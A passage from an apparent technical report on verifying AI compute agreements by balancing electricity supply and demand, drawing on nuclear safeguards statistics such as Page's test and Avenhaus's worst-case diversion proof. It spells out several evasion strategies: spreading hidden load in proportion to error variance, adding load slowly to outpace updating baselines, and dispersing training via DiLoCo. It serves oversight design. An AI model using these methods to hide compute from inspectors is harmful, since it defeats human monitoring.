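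The models are deliberately simple. Each side invests once, so neither can respond to the other, and the cyberattack model omits the tendency of similar tools to find the same vulnerabilities, which would help the defender. A hidden project might also gain more from surprise than its share of computing suggests. The models are therefore more useful for showing that the outcome can depend on scale than for predicting the scale at which growth starts to favour the defenders.

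### Power without chips

A diverter also needs chips to use undetected power for computation. A hidden load of 12 GW would need the equivalent of about 11 million H100s, more than two-thirds of the roughly 15 million that Epoch AI estimates had reached customers by late 2025. At Epoch's typical cost of $30 billion per gigawatt, building that much capacity would cost about $360 billion.

Koopmanschap and Barten use production figures to put a rough bound on the largest cluster that could already be hidden. Researchers had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that they could trace many of the rest, which would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. If these were all H100s and belonged to one diverter, they would draw about 1.9 GW including cooling. In 100 days they could perform 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, seven times as much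 as Grok 4's training run.

For now, the supply of chips therefore limits a diverter more than the world electricity balance does. Reducing the relative error of that balance from 0.1 to 0.02 percent would lower the detection limit from 12 to 2.4 GW, which is still more than the missing chips could use. If the same share of new chips went missing while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold a year and efficiency 1.6-fold, the missing chips would need 12 GW, the current detection limit, in about four years. Counting chips as they leave the factory could prevent that but would not find those already missing.

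## Splitting the balance into local areas

The missing chips could draw about 1.9 GW, too little to show up in a balance of the world's electricity. If they all ran in one district, though, they would use as much power as nearly two million homes, and an inspector with a separate balance for that district could hardly overlook them.

### One area among 3,600

Suppose the inspector divides the 3.6 TW electricity system into 3,600 areas of 1 GW and draws up a balance for each. If each balance has a relative error of 0.5 percent, its standard deviation is 5 MW. An error of 0.5 percent is realistic, since the residuals of Australian networks of about this size varied by 0.1 to 0.4 percent from day to day. The detection limit for one area is 3.29 × 5 MW, or about 16 MW.

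That figure applies to an inspector who tests only one area. With 3,600 tests at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent each, about 180 areas would raise a false alarm in every round of balances. To keep the chance of even one false alarm at 5 percent, the inspector needs a much stricter test in each area. If the errors are independent, the rates are related by

**1 − overall rate = (1 − rate per area)^(number of areas).**

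For 3,600 areas, the false-alarm rate per area has to be about 1 in 70,000. This raises the threshold from 1.645 to 4.19 standard deviations, or 21 MW, and the detection limit to about 29 MW. The increase is small for so many tests because the tail of a normal distribution falls off so steeply.

A hidden 1 GW site would double its area's supply. Even if the error doubled too, the residual would be 100 standard deviations above zero.

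### Spreading the load

A diverter can respond by using many small sites. If it hides 5 MW in each of the 3,600 areas, it diverts 18 GW in total. Each 5 MW diversion is only one standard deviation, so it has less than a 0.1 percent chance of raising an alarm. Two or three areas would probably raise alarms, but investigating them would uncover only 10 or 15 MW.

Adding up the local residuals exposes the diversion if the errors are independent. The standard deviation of the sum is then 5 MW times the square root of 3,600, or 300 MW, and the 18 GW diversion is 60 times that. If the whole error is shared, the standard deviation rises to 18 GW. The diversion then equals one standard deviation, and the inspector has a 26 percent chance of noticing it.

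The next table shows how a 1 GW diversion becomes harder to detect in the local balances as the diverter spreads it over more areas, assuming independent errors and an overall false-alarm rate of 5 percent.

| Areas used | Hidden power in each | Chance that any local test raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 MW | almost 100% |
| 50 | 20 MW | almost 100% |
| 100 | 10 MW | 78% |
| 200 | 5 MW | 18% |
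| 3,600 | 0.28 MW | 6% |

The balance of the whole system has a 95 percent chance of detecting this diversion, however the diverter spreads it. But a shared error of 0.1 percent reduces that chance to 9 percent. Local balances therefore keep a diverter from concentrating its power use, and the whole-system balance keeps it from dispersing a large amount, unless the error is shared.

The inspector can use both tests by dividing the permitted false alarms between them. If the inspector allots 2.5 percent to the total and 2.5 percent to all the local tests together, the limit for the total rises from 0.99 to 1.08 GW and the local limit rises from 29 to 30 MW.

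Some diversions would probably escape both the local tests and the test on the total. Scher and Thiergart consider a scheme with 20 data centres of 5,000 H100s each, which would draw about 9 MW per site and 185 MW in all, including cooling. If each site were in a different area, the local tests would have a 22 percent chance of raising an alarm, and the test on the total would have a 15 percent chance, even with independent errors.

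A government can usually spread a diversion only over its own territory, so the relevant total is national. In a country with 360 of the 3,600 areas, hiding 18 GW would mean diverting 50 MW from each area, which the local tests would easily detect. With a shared error of 0.1 percent, the limit for the national total would be about 1.2 GW, a tenth of the limit for the world.

### The best test against a careful diverter

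An inspector with thousands of local residuals has no better test than adding them up into the overall balance when a diverter spreads a given total in the way that is hardest to detect. The statisticians Avenhaus and Jaech published a proof of this in 1981. They were writing about nuclear material, and their result covers balances subdivided in time or space.

Avenhaus (1982), in *Analysis of Decision Procedures for a Sequence of Inventory Periods*, treats the problem as a game between an inspector and a plant operator. The operator gains from an undetected diversion but loses from a detected one or a false alarm, while the inspector loses in all three cases. Nobody can reliably quantify these gains and losses, but Avenhaus shows that their values don't matter once the inspector has set a false-alarm rate. The inspector then tries to maximize the probability of detection, and the operator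 tries to minimize it.

The argument is easiest to follow with independent errors. Let the diverter take M₁ from the first area, M₂ from the second and so on, up to a fixed total M, and let the errors have standard deviations s₁, s₂ and so on. If the inspector knew these amounts, the best test would be the one that Neyman and Pearson derived in 1933. It compares how likely the observed residuals are with and without the diversion. For normally distributed errors, this means adding up the residuals after multiplying each by Mᵢ/sᵢ², so that areas with a large diversion or a small error count for more. The diversion then moves the weighted sum by d standard deviations, where

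**d² = M₁²/s₁² + M₂²/s₂² + … + Mₙ²/sₙ².**

The diverter wants d to be as small as possible without reducing M. The solution is to take from each area in proportion to the variance of its error:

**Mᵢ = M × sᵢ² / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²).**

With these amounts, the weight Mᵢ/sᵢ² is the same in every area, so the inspector's best test is the plain sum of the residuals, and d is M divided by the standard deviation of that sum. The inspector doesn't need to know how the diverter spread the power to use this test, because the sum contains all of M however it was spread. No other test can guarantee a higher chance of detection, because none does better against the worst spread.

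Suppose the balances of two areas have errors with standard deviations of 5 and 10 MW. The variances are 25 and 100, so the diverter should take 20 percent from the first area and 80 percent from the second. The sum of the two balances has a standard deviation of 11.2 MW and a detection limit of 37 MW. If the diverter took the same amount from both areas and the inspector knew it, the inspector could give the more accurate balance four times the weight of the other and lower the limit to 29 MW.

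Avenhaus's proof also allows for correlated errors. The diverter then takes from each area in proportion to the covariance between that area's error and the error of the total. If all areas are alike, the diverter takes equally from each, which looks exactly like a shared error. If every area has an unexplained surplus of 0.5 percent, the inspector can't tell whether the supply meters read high or someone is taking 0.5 percent of the power everywhere. Splitting the balance therefore can't lower the limit that a shared error sets for the total.

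Splitting the balance by time does not improve detection of the worst-case diversion either. In *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material*, Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg (1985) report that the best test against such a diversion ignores all the inventories between the first and the last, although subdividing a year had seemed a natural way to improve detection in large plants, where measurement errors are large. Avenhaus and Spannagel (1997) reach the same conclusion for space in *Tritium Accountancy and Unmeasurable Inventories in Fusion Reactors*, which studies a laboratory that handles tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used as fusion fuel. A single balance area covering the whole laboratory gives the best chance of detecting a loss. They call the lower chance of detection with separate areas "the penalty of localization".

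The result assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution and that the inspector knows their variances and covariances. It also assumes that the diverter is free to divide the total among all the areas or periods. The inspector must care only about whether a diversion took place, not when or where, and must wait until the end of the whole period to decide.

The operator must also report the readings truthfully. *Verification of the Near Real Time Accountancy Data* analyses the case where the operator may falsify them. The best test then combines the balance with the differences between the operator's measurements and the inspector's, weighting each according to its variance.

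### What local balances still add

Diverters may be unable to achieve the worst-case spread, because finding and equipping a site in every area takes money and people, and each site is another chance of discovery. If a diverter can manage only one 30 MW site, the local tests would detect it about 96 percent of the time, but a test of the total would raise an alarm only 6 percent of the time, even with independent errors.

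Avenhaus and Spannagel compare a single overall test with separate tests for two areas that have equal, independent errors. They choose a loss that the overall test misses half the time. Separate tests with the same overall false-alarm rate of 5 percent miss it 62 percent of the time if the loss is split evenly between the areas, but 35 percent if it is all in one. The separate tests do better than the overall test when one area has less than about a fifth of the loss.

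In his earlier study, Avenhaus also considered an operator who takes everything in one randomly chosen period, which is like a diverter with one site in an unknown area. Among tests that use a fixed weighted sum of the balances, the plain sum is again best. But he could not derive the best overall test for this case, and in simulations the operator's best choice of period did not follow the pattern he had expected. The theorem therefore doesn't justify giving up local tests when a diverter has to concentrate its power use.

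Local balances can also reveal an uneven diversion when the error is shared. Suppose each of the 3,600 areas has an independent error of 5 MW, plus a shared error of 0.5 percent. A diverter hides 10 MW in each of 1,800 areas and nothing in the rest. The total of 18 GW could still be a shared error. But a shared error would move all the residuals together, whereas this diversion raises their standard deviation around the average from 5 to about 7 MW, which is far too large a change to be chance in a sample of 3,600. To avoid detection, the diverter has to spread its hidden load across nearly every area in proportion to supply.

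A balance for the whole system can show that power is missing, but not where. A residual of 2 GW could come from anywhere in a 3.6 TW system, whereas a residual of 50 MW in one district narrows the inspector's search to the substations there. Similarly, frequent balances help the inspector notice a diversion sooner, but they somewhat reduce the overall chance of detecting it.

### Meters on the boundaries

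Every local balance needs a record of the power that crosses the area's boundary. If the 3,600 areas formed a square grid with 60 on each side, they would have 7,080 shared borders, and several power lines may cross a single border. Dividing each area into four would raise the number of shared borders to 28,560.

These flows can be much larger than the area's own consumption. Suppose 4 GW enters an area and 3 GW passes through to its neighbours. Independent errors of 0.5 percent in the two measurements are 20 and 15 MW, which combine to 25 MW. The detection limit for this area tested alone is then 82 MW instead of 16 MW, although it uses no more power than the others. Matching the calibration of the meters on both sides would lower the limit, because the common part of their error applies only to the 1 GW difference.

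Neighbouring areas should use the same reading for the line between them. An error in that reading then raises one residual and lowers the other by the same amount, so it cancels when the inspector adds them up. In the tritium laboratory, for example, one measurement records both the gas leaving the experiment and the gas entering the cleaning system. An error in an intermediate inventory likewise cancels when consecutive periods are added, because the same inventory closes one period and opens the next.

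The residuals of neighbouring areas are also not independent, because the areas share boundary meter readings. A surplus next to an equally large deficit suggests a faulty boundary meter, as with the missing data between two Australian networks. A diverter could tamper with a boundary meter to make its load appear in the next area, but the total would still include that load.

### More areas as energy use grows

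Local balances keep the amount of power that can be diverted undetected in one place from rising only if each area's throughput stays the same. As total throughput grows, the inspector therefore has to add areas and the meters on their boundaries. The next table compares adding 1 GW areas with keeping the present 3,600 areas and letting each one grow. The limits are adjusted for the number of tests and calculated with independent errors of 0.5 percent per area.

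| Throughput | Areas of 1 GW | Limit in one such area | Limit for their total | Limit in one area if there are still 3,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 TW | 3,600 | 29 MW | 1.0 GW | 29 MW |
| 20 TW | 20,000 | 31 MW | 2.3 GW | 162 MW |
| 10,000 TW | 10 million | 37 MW | 52 GW | 81 GW |

As the number of areas grows, the amount of power that can be diverted undetected in each one rises slightly, even if the areas stay the same size, because the inspector has to allow for more tests. The total across all areas still grows with the square root of their number, and an error shared between areas would make it grow in proportion to throughput. Adding areas therefore limits the size of each hidden site but not the number of sites.

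Smaller areas make dispersal harder. A 100-day training run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs about 320 MW with current chips. With areas of 1 GW, a diverter would have to split that load among about 30 areas, with about 11 MW in each, to have an even chance of avoiding every local alarm. If the inspector instead used 180,000 areas of 20 MW, the size of the example town, and could keep the error at 0.5 percent, the diverter would need about 2,000 sites of 160 kW, each with about 140 H100-equivalents.

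### Training across many sites

Whether a diverter could use 30 sites or 2,000 depends on how well AI training works when the chips are far apart. In ordinary training, each chip calculates adjustments to the model from its own share of the data, and all the chips combine their adjustments before the next step. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, they do this several times a second, which is difficult over long distances. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 200 gigabytes. Sending it once over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 27 minutes.

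DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, reduces the number of exchanges. Each site trains its own copy of the model for H steps without contacting the others. The sites then average their changes, use the average to update a common model, and start again from that model. If H is 500 and each step takes ten seconds, the slow connection would have 83 minutes for each exchange. A variant sends the model in fragments at different times, which also reduces the peak load on the connection.

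Waiting longer between exchanges makes the model worse, because the copies drift apart. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) reports that DiLoCo can match or beat ordinary training for the same amount of computation, but performs worse as H rises. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) found that raising H to 1,000 had little effect on a model with 160 million parameters but noticeably harmed models with 600 million and 1.5 billion. After training on 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words), DiLoCo's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 18.65 with H at 100, 22.67 at 500 and 28.17 at 1,000. But more frequent exchanges leave the chips idle for longer. The paper also cites earlier evidence that DiLoCo gets worse as the number of sites increases.

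These models are tiny compared with the largest ones, so the results may not carry over. If larger models tolerate long gaps less well, a diverter with slow connections would have the most trouble with the models that matter most to an agreement.

The most favourable evidence for dispersal comes from Google. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a system in which groups of chips, called learners, train at their own pace and send fragments of their models to a central synchroniser. The synchroniser waits for only a minimum number of learners and gives more weight to those that have processed more data. The resulting models performed about as well as conventionally trained ones.

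Google's main aim was to keep training going when chips fail. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips that each failed about once a year, the system did useful work 40 percent of the time when the chips formed a single group, and 86 percent when they were split into 16 learners. The physical experiments used only thousands of chips. If someone diverting power used the same design, a raid on one site wouldn't stop the others, although a raid on the synchroniser might.

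Sixteen learners is about half of the 30 or so sites that a diverter would need with 1 GW areas, so training across that many sites seems plausible. None of these experiments comes close to 2,000 sites. Each site also has to store a full copy of the model and the working data for training it, which limits the size of model that a 160 kW site can handle.

Openly planned distributed training would use much larger sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10 GW run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, with more than 800 MW at each. A local balance would reveal any of these sites. Epoch AI expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts before they spread a run out this way. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on AI governance, distinguishes large companies that link a few distant clusters from communities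 that train models together over the internet. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) similarly separates training over the internet from linking gigawatt data centres owned by one company.

Once a diverter has a trained model, it can run copies at thousands of small sites without fast connections between them, because the copies don't need to exchange updates, provided the model fits on the chips at each site. Baker and colleagues therefore want inspectors to check for large, decentralised collections of AI chips as well as hidden data centres. If each site uses too little power to be detected in its local balance, their combined use can be detected only in the total, so the shared error determines how many such sites a diverter can run.

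## Testing balances as they arrive

So far the inspector has judged each balance once, at the end of its period. A yearly balance that comes out in January is too late to stop a 100-day computation that finished in May. With a sequential test, the inspector adds each new balance to the earlier ones and raises an alarm as soon as the total passes a threshold. Frequent balances are no more likely than one overall balance to detect the worst-case diversion, as Avenhaus and Jaech proved, but they can reveal a diversion sooner. They can also remove much of the shared error if the inspector can compare them with a period free of diversion.

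### Wald's probability ratio test

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test in the 1940s. After each balance, the inspector works out how much likelier the residual x would be if someone were diverting D watts than if nobody were. For normally distributed errors with standard deviation s, the logarithm of this ratio is

**evidence from one balance = (D/s²) × (x − D/2).**

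A residual above D/2 is evidence of a diversion, and one below D/2 is evidence against one. The inspector adds up the evidence and stops when the total crosses an upper or a lower limit. For a 5 percent chance of each type of error, the limits are about +2.94 and −2.94, which correspond to odds of 19 to 1.

Suppose the inspector balances the world's electricity daily to look for a diversion of 1 GW, and each balance has an independent error of 5 GW, or 0.14 percent of 3.6 TW. Wald's test reaches a decision after 132 days on average, because the evidence is often clear early. A single balance with the same error rates would have to cover 271 days.

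The test suits an inspector who has to choose once between "diversion from the start" and "no diversion". It works less well for permanent monitoring. If the inspector declares that there is no diversion and stops testing, a diverter can begin the next day. If the inspector instead ignores the lower limit and keeps updating the total, it drifts downwards while nobody diverts power. After a year without diversion, a 1 GW diversion would need about another year to bring the total back to zero.

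### Page's cumulative sum

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a simple remedy, which is to never let the sum fall below zero. The update rule is

**new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + residual − k).**

The inspector raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold. The allowance k is usually half the diversion the inspector most wants to detect, as in Wald's test. The sum keeps returning to zero when there is no diversion, but climbs if a steady diversion is larger than k.

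The next table applies the test to invented residuals for a 1 GW area, with a hidden load that starts on day 5. Each daily balance has an independent error of 5 MW. The inspector is looking for a hidden load of 5 MW, so k is 2.5 MW. A threshold of 32 MW gives one false alarm every ten years on average.

| Day | Residual (MW) | Old sum + residual − 2.5 | New sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | −5.5 | 0 |
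| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | −5 | −4.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 9 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 6 | 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 7 | 12 | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| 8 | 4 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| 9 | 8 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| 10 | −2 | 17.0 | 17.0 |
| 11 | 10 | 24.5 | 24.5 |
| 12 | 7 | 29.0 | 29.0 |
| 13 | 3 | 29.5 | 29.5 |
| 14 | 6 | 33.0 | 33.0 (alarm) |

The alarm comes on the tenth day of the diversion, slightly sooner than the average of 13 days. No single day in the run looks suspicious. An inspector who tested each day separately, with the same false alarm rate, would need a threshold of 17 MW and would take about 140 days on average to notice this load.

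Nuclear accountants took up both methods. *Timely Detection of Materials Loss* (Markin and Shipley, 1982) compares Wald's test, Page's test and a modified Page's test by how long each takes to detect a loss and how likely each is to detect an abrupt one.

### How long detection takes

If A is the average number of periods between false alarms, a common approximation for the average delay before Page's test detects a steady diversion is

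**delay ≈ 2s² ln(A) / D².**

On average, the evidence grows by D²/(2s²) per period during a diversion, and a threshold of about ln(A) keeps false alarms at least A periods apart. Dividing the threshold by the growth per period gives a detection delay of about 2s² ln(A)/D² periods. With daily balances, s = 5 GW, D = 1 GW and one false alarm in ten years, the delay is about 410 days.

That is too pessimistic, because the formula is accurate only when A is very large compared with 2s²/D². When each day adds little evidence, the sum moves slowly and gets few chances to reach the threshold by accident, so the inspector can use a lower threshold. If the sum is treated as moving continuously, two equations link the threshold h, measured in the same units as Wald's evidence, to A and the delay:

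**A = (2s²/D²) × (exp(h) − h − 1)**

**delay = (2s²/D²) × (h − 1 + exp(−h)).**

In the example, h is about 4.4 instead of 8.2, and the average delay is 170 days. The next table compares the two calculations for diversions of other sizes, using a test designed for each size.

| Diversion | Delay from the simple formula | Delay from the fuller equations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 GW | 1,640 days | 430 days |
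| 1 GW | 410 days | 170 days |
| 2 GW | 103 days | 59 days |
| 5 GW | 16 days | 13 days |

By either calculation, the inspector would usually not detect a 1 GW diversion until after a 100-day computation had finished. To cut the average delay to 100 days, the inspector would need a daily error of at most 3.5 GW, or about 0.1 percent of 3.6 TW.

The simple formula also implies that if s is a fixed percentage of throughput, doubling throughput doubles s and quadruples the delay in detecting the same diversion. The detection limit for a single balance would only double. The fuller equations also give a factor of four if the inspector allows four times as long between false alarms. If false alarms stay ten years apart, the delay increases less, from 13 to 41 days for a 5 GW diversion and from 170 to 430 days for 1 GW.

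The delay grows more slowly because it can't exceed the average time between false alarms. As it approaches that limit, an alarm becomes weaker evidence that anyone is diverting power. If throughput doubled twice more, the test would take about four and a half years to detect a diversion of 1 GW, and it would still raise a false alarm every ten years on average.

### Constant errors and trusted baselines

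These delays apply when the daily errors are independent. A constant shared error never averages out, and Page's test can't distinguish it from a steady diversion.

In *Safeguards modeling for studies of pyroprocessing input accountancy*, Barker, Hargreaves and colleagues give an example from a computer model of a plant that recycles reactor fuel in molten salt. The residual for uranium-235 was negative in all twelve monthly balances, ranging from −2.0 to −3.2 kg. The calculated standard deviation was 1.6 kg, so no single month was far outside the expected range. But the residuals add up to −33 kg, almost six times the standard deviation expected for the sum if the monthly errors were independent. Theft of 2.7 kg a month from such a plant would have brought the average residual close to zero, making the accounts appear to balance.

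However, the residual varied by only about 0.3 kg from month to month. An inspector who knew that nobody had taken any uranium during those months could use the average of −2.7 kg as a baseline and test later balances against it. A theft of 1 kg a month would then stand out quickly. Similarly, a diversion of electricity that starts after a trusted baseline has been established appears as a change in the residual, even if the constant error is much larger than the diversion.

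The baseline is also subject to error. If the inspector of the 3.6 TW system sets it by averaging a year of daily residuals, its standard deviation is 0.26 GW. A baseline that is too high by that amount raises the average delay in detecting a 1 GW diversion from 170 to about 265 days, while one that is too low by the same amount causes false alarms every three years instead of every ten. Averaging over a longer period reduces both problems but postpones the start of effective monitoring.

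As with the Australian networks, the baseline includes any diversion already under way, so later comparisons with it can't reveal that diversion. An AI agreement would have this problem from its first day, because the million or so chips that researchers can't trace might already be running, and the baseline would then include their 1.9 GW. The inspector needs evidence from outside the energy accounts that no power was being diverted during the baseline period.

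### Drift in meters and demand

Baselines also go out of date. Meters age, utilities replace them, and customers buy equipment that the old meters record less accurately. In a 3.6 TW system, a shift of only 0.03 percent in the supply meters' average error relative to the customers' meters would look like a new 1 GW load.

Growth in demand makes the residual drift even if the meters don't change. Suppose the supply meters always read 0.5 percent high. If demand grows by 2.8 percent in a year, adding 100 GW, the residual rises by 0.5 GW. The inspector can correct for this by expressing the baseline as a percentage of throughput, provided the new demand has the same metering errors as the old.

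An inspector who keeps updating the baseline can avoid false alarms from drift, but a diverter can then escape detection by adding load slowly. Suppose the baseline is always the average of the past year, and the diverter adds 1 GW of hidden load evenly over five years. The baseline lags about half a year behind, so the residual never exceeds it by more than about 0.1 GW, apart from random error. A fixed baseline would eventually reveal this diversion, but it would also cause a false alarm whenever the meters drifted far enough. The inspector can't distinguish diversion from drift using the balances alone, so the drift has to be measured separately, for example by retesting a sample of meters.

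### Errors that carry over between periods

Many errors last longer than a day but are not permanent. For example, hot weather can make an estimate of line losses too low for a week. If today's error is positive, tomorrow's is likely to be positive too, so several days of balances contain less information than they would if their errors were independent.

Suppose errors on consecutive days have a correlation of 0.5, which halves with each further day between them. Over a long period, the variance of the total error is three times what it would be with independent errors. An inspector who kept the old threshold would get a false alarm about every nine months instead of every ten years. Raising the threshold to restore the ten-year interval would increase the delay in detecting a 1 GW diversion from 170 to about 360 days.

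Correlations that don't fade add more to the uncertainty of a running total. Beedgen (1988), in *Statistical Near-Real-Time Accountancy Procedures Applied to AGNS Minirun Data Using PROSA*, calculated the errors for part of the Barnwell reprocessing plant, assuming it ran exactly as planned. A five-hour balance had a standard deviation of 8.1 kg of uranium. If the errors had been independent, the total of 19 such balances would have had a standard deviation of 35 kg. The calculated figure was 81 kg, because a persistent error in the input measurements gave most pairs of balances a correlation of 0.28.

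Accountants usually remove such correlations before applying Page's test. They use the earlier balances to predict the next one and test only the difference between the prediction and the actual balance. *The Power of Priors* (Shoman and Honnold, 2022) explains that the predictions improve as balances accumulate, so later differences vary less and a loss becomes easier to detect.

This procedure works like an automatic baseline. If all the balances share a constant error, the prediction gradually approaches their average, and subtracting the prediction removes the error. But it also removes any steady loss that was there from the beginning. *A Statistic Sensitive to Deviations from the Zero-Loss Condition* applied a related test to a simulated reprocessing plant and accordingly reports a high chance of detecting abrupt and gradual losses when they follow a period without loss.

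### Near-real-time accounting at a large plant

The largest gains reported for near-real-time accounting depend on an initial period without diversion. *Investigations on Detection Sensitivity of the NRTA Method* (Gupta, Bicking and Koutsouvelis, 1985) simulated a plant that reprocessed 1,000 tonnes of fuel a year, somewhat more than Rokkasho's planned capacity. The simulated operator measured incoming plutonium with an error of 1 percent and drew up a balance every ten working days, or 20 a year. The first year was free of diversion. In the second year, a thief took plutonium either all in one period or in equal amounts over all 20 periods.

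With a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, Page's test had a 95 percent chance of detecting an abrupt loss of 17 kg or a gradual loss of 28 kg. A conventional yearly balance could detect only losses of more than 350 kg. Page's test was almost certain to detect an abrupt loss of 25 kg within three weeks. Reducing the input error to 0.5 percent lowered the detectable losses to 11 kg if abrupt and 18 kg if gradual, both still more than one significant quantity.

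This twelve- to twentyfold improvement is consistent with the proof that frequent balances don't help against a worst-case diversion, because the diverter in that proof can spread the loss over all the periods. Here the diverter has to leave the first year untouched, so the inspector can learn the plant's persistent errors from that year.

Gupta and colleagues argue that the IAEA routinely has clean periods to use, since it had never reported a diversion from the plants it inspected. That is a weak guarantee if the IAEA relied mainly on the same accounts to find no diversion. Hundreds of kilograms could have gone missing in a year that passed its annual balance. The test may also lose sensitivity if a thief removes material in one period and returns part of it in another, so Gupta and colleagues recommend using several tests on the same data.

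The simulations also show how the limit depends on the size of the plant:

| Fuel per year | Plutonium held in the process | Detectable abrupt loss | Detectable gradual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tonnes | 450 kg | 17 kg | 28 kg |
| 100 tonnes | 45 kg | 1.7 kg | 2.8 kg |
| 100 tonnes | 450 kg | about 8 kg | about 10 kg |

When stocks shrink along with throughput, the detection limit falls in exact proportion to plant size. Gupta and colleagues attribute this mainly to systematic error in the input measurement. Sequential testing therefore lowers the limit considerably, but it still rises with throughput. If a small plant keeps a large stock, errors in measuring that stock set the limit instead. Electricity grids store little energy, so they resemble the cases in the first two rows more than the one in the third.

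Gupta and colleagues caution that their figures indicate trends and that a real plant may do worse. The leak at Thorp, which took eight months to show up in the accounts, suggests the same.

### The PROSA trial

PROSA, short for "program for statistical analysis", is software that applies sequential tests to near-real-time accounts. Beedgen, who came from the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre, where PROSA was in use, tried it on measurements that Allied-General Nuclear Services had collected at Barnwell in May 1981, while pumping uranium solution through the plant for a week. He used 19 five-hour balances of four columns that purified the solution.

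He applied four tests, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm over all 19 balances. Page's test, a test of the running total, and a test that estimated the pattern of loss from the balances raised no alarm. The fourth, the Power One test, raised a slight alarm at the eighth balance, but it didn't indicate a loss, because more uranium seemed to have left the columns than had entered them.

Looking for an explanation, Beedgen corrected the readings of one column, which the measuring system had recorded as empty for about 60 hours because of a fault. He also averaged five hourly readings for each inventory, and concluded that the 20 percent error originally assumed for the columns' contents was too small. With the revised data and a larger assumed error, none of the tests he reran raised an alarm.

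The trial showed that sequential tests can help staff find faults in their instruments. It also showed that the results depend heavily on the assumed measurement errors. An analyst who responds to an alarm by assuming larger errors may dismiss a real loss as measurement error, so an inspector should set the assumed size of the errors before seeing the balances.

A sequential test of the running total allows an early decision but is less sensitive to a steady loss than a single test at the end. In Beedgen's calculation for planned operation, the sequential test could detect a loss spread evenly over the 95 hours with 95 percent probability if it came to about 320 kg, compared with 267 kg for the single test. Both limits are large, roughly half of the 570 kg that would have flowed through, because the instruments were designed mainly to monitor the process.

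### Machine learning

Since 2020, researchers have tried to improve on Page's test with neural networks, which can use temperatures, pressures and other readings that don't measure nuclear material directly. In *Applied Machine Learning for Simulated Reprocessing Safeguards*, Shoman, Cipiti and colleagues (2021) trained networks to predict how a simulated plant normally behaves. A second program flagged hours when the predictions were unusually poor, and enough flags within a set time raised an alarm.

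This system detected losses better than Page's test under ideal conditions, including plenty of training data and sensors calibrated against each other so that all had the same systematic error. Shoman and colleagues simulated 100 years of operation to supply the data. When each sensor had its own error, the system did worse than Page's test and missed most kinds of loss. A temporary disturbance, such as a leak, also left the predictions less accurate after it had ended, because the neural networks had learned a baseline that, like any other, could go out of date.

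A system trained on examples of losses avoids some of these problems, but it can miss types of loss it wasn't trained on. Shoman and Honnold trained such a system on a simulated uranium enrichment plant and scored it from 0 to 1, with lower scores for missed losses and false alarms. After training on one type of loss, it scored 0.99 on that type but only 0.02 and 0.00 on two others. Training on artificial, randomly generated losses instead raised the scores on those two to 0.60 and 0.57, but lowered the score on the first type to 0.41. A diverter who knew which patterns an inspector had used for training could choose a different pattern.

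Some newer methods are also meant to find the source of a loss. In *Enhancing Nuclear Safeguards with Time Series Sketching-Based Nuclear Material Loss Tracking*, Huang, Evans and colleagues compress the sensor readings to filter out noise and predict the next ones. A model that can interpret diagrams then traces the unexpected readings upstream to where the loss began. They report that the method found types of loss that weren't in its training data, but they too used simulated data.

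Real plants are slow to supply better data. *Implementation Challenges and Proposed Suggestions for Nuclear Material Accounting Management* (He, Bai and colleagues, 2022) recommends designing near-real-time accounting into China's new reprocessing plants from the start, because adding instruments to an existing plant speeds up detection but also adds measurement uncertainty. An electricity inspector would have years of real meter data to train on, but few if any confirmed examples of hidden data centres, and could not be certain that the ordinary data contain none.

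## Whether better meters can keep pace

Inaccurate readings limit what statistical tests can detect, so an inspector who wants to catch smaller diversions may also ask for better meters. Where shared error dominates, utilities would have to reduce the relative error as fast as throughput rises to keep the detection limit constant. The error would have to halve every 23 years if throughput grows by 3 percent a year, and in less than four years if it grows by 20 percent a year.

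### One reading, from generator to account

A power station that sends out 500 MW at 22,000 volts produces a current of about 15,000 amperes, far too much for a meter to measure directly. A current transformer reduces it to 5 amperes, and a voltage transformer reduces the voltage to 110 volts. The meter measures the power of these smaller signals, and the operator's computer multiplies the result by 600,000. An error of one watt at the meter therefore becomes an error of 600 kW in the recorded output.

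Manufacturers sell all three devices in accuracy classes. The class number is the largest percentage error a device may have under specified conditions. Large power stations commonly use class 0.2 for all three. The best class in the international standard for meters is 0.1, while household meters are usually class 1 or 2.

The current transformer uses a little of the current to magnetise its iron core, so its output is slightly too small and slightly shifted in time. The shift affects the measured power because power depends on how closely the current and voltage rise and fall together. A class 0.2 transformer may shift the current by a sixth of a degree, or about 9 microseconds on a 50 Hz grid. If the power factor (real power divided by the product of voltage and current) is 0.9, that shift changes the measured power by 0.14 percent. At a power factor of 0.5, the change is 0.5 percent.

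The voltage transformer has similar errors, and the wires between it and the meter lose some voltage. A loss of 0.1 volts out of 110 lowers the reading by 0.09 percent. Wires never add voltage, so this error lowers the reading at every station that does not correct for it.

Suppose each of the three devices is equally likely to have any error up to 0.2 percent in either direction. Their combined error then has a standard deviation of 0.2 percent, which the time shifts raise to 0.23 percent at a power factor of 0.9. Replacing the meter with a perfect one would only reduce this to 0.20 percent, because most of the error comes from the transformers.

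The settlement record can add much larger errors. If a technician enters the current transformer's ratio as 14,000 to 5 instead of 15,000 to 5, the accounts will understate the station's output by 33 MW, however good the meter is.

### What the best laboratories achieve

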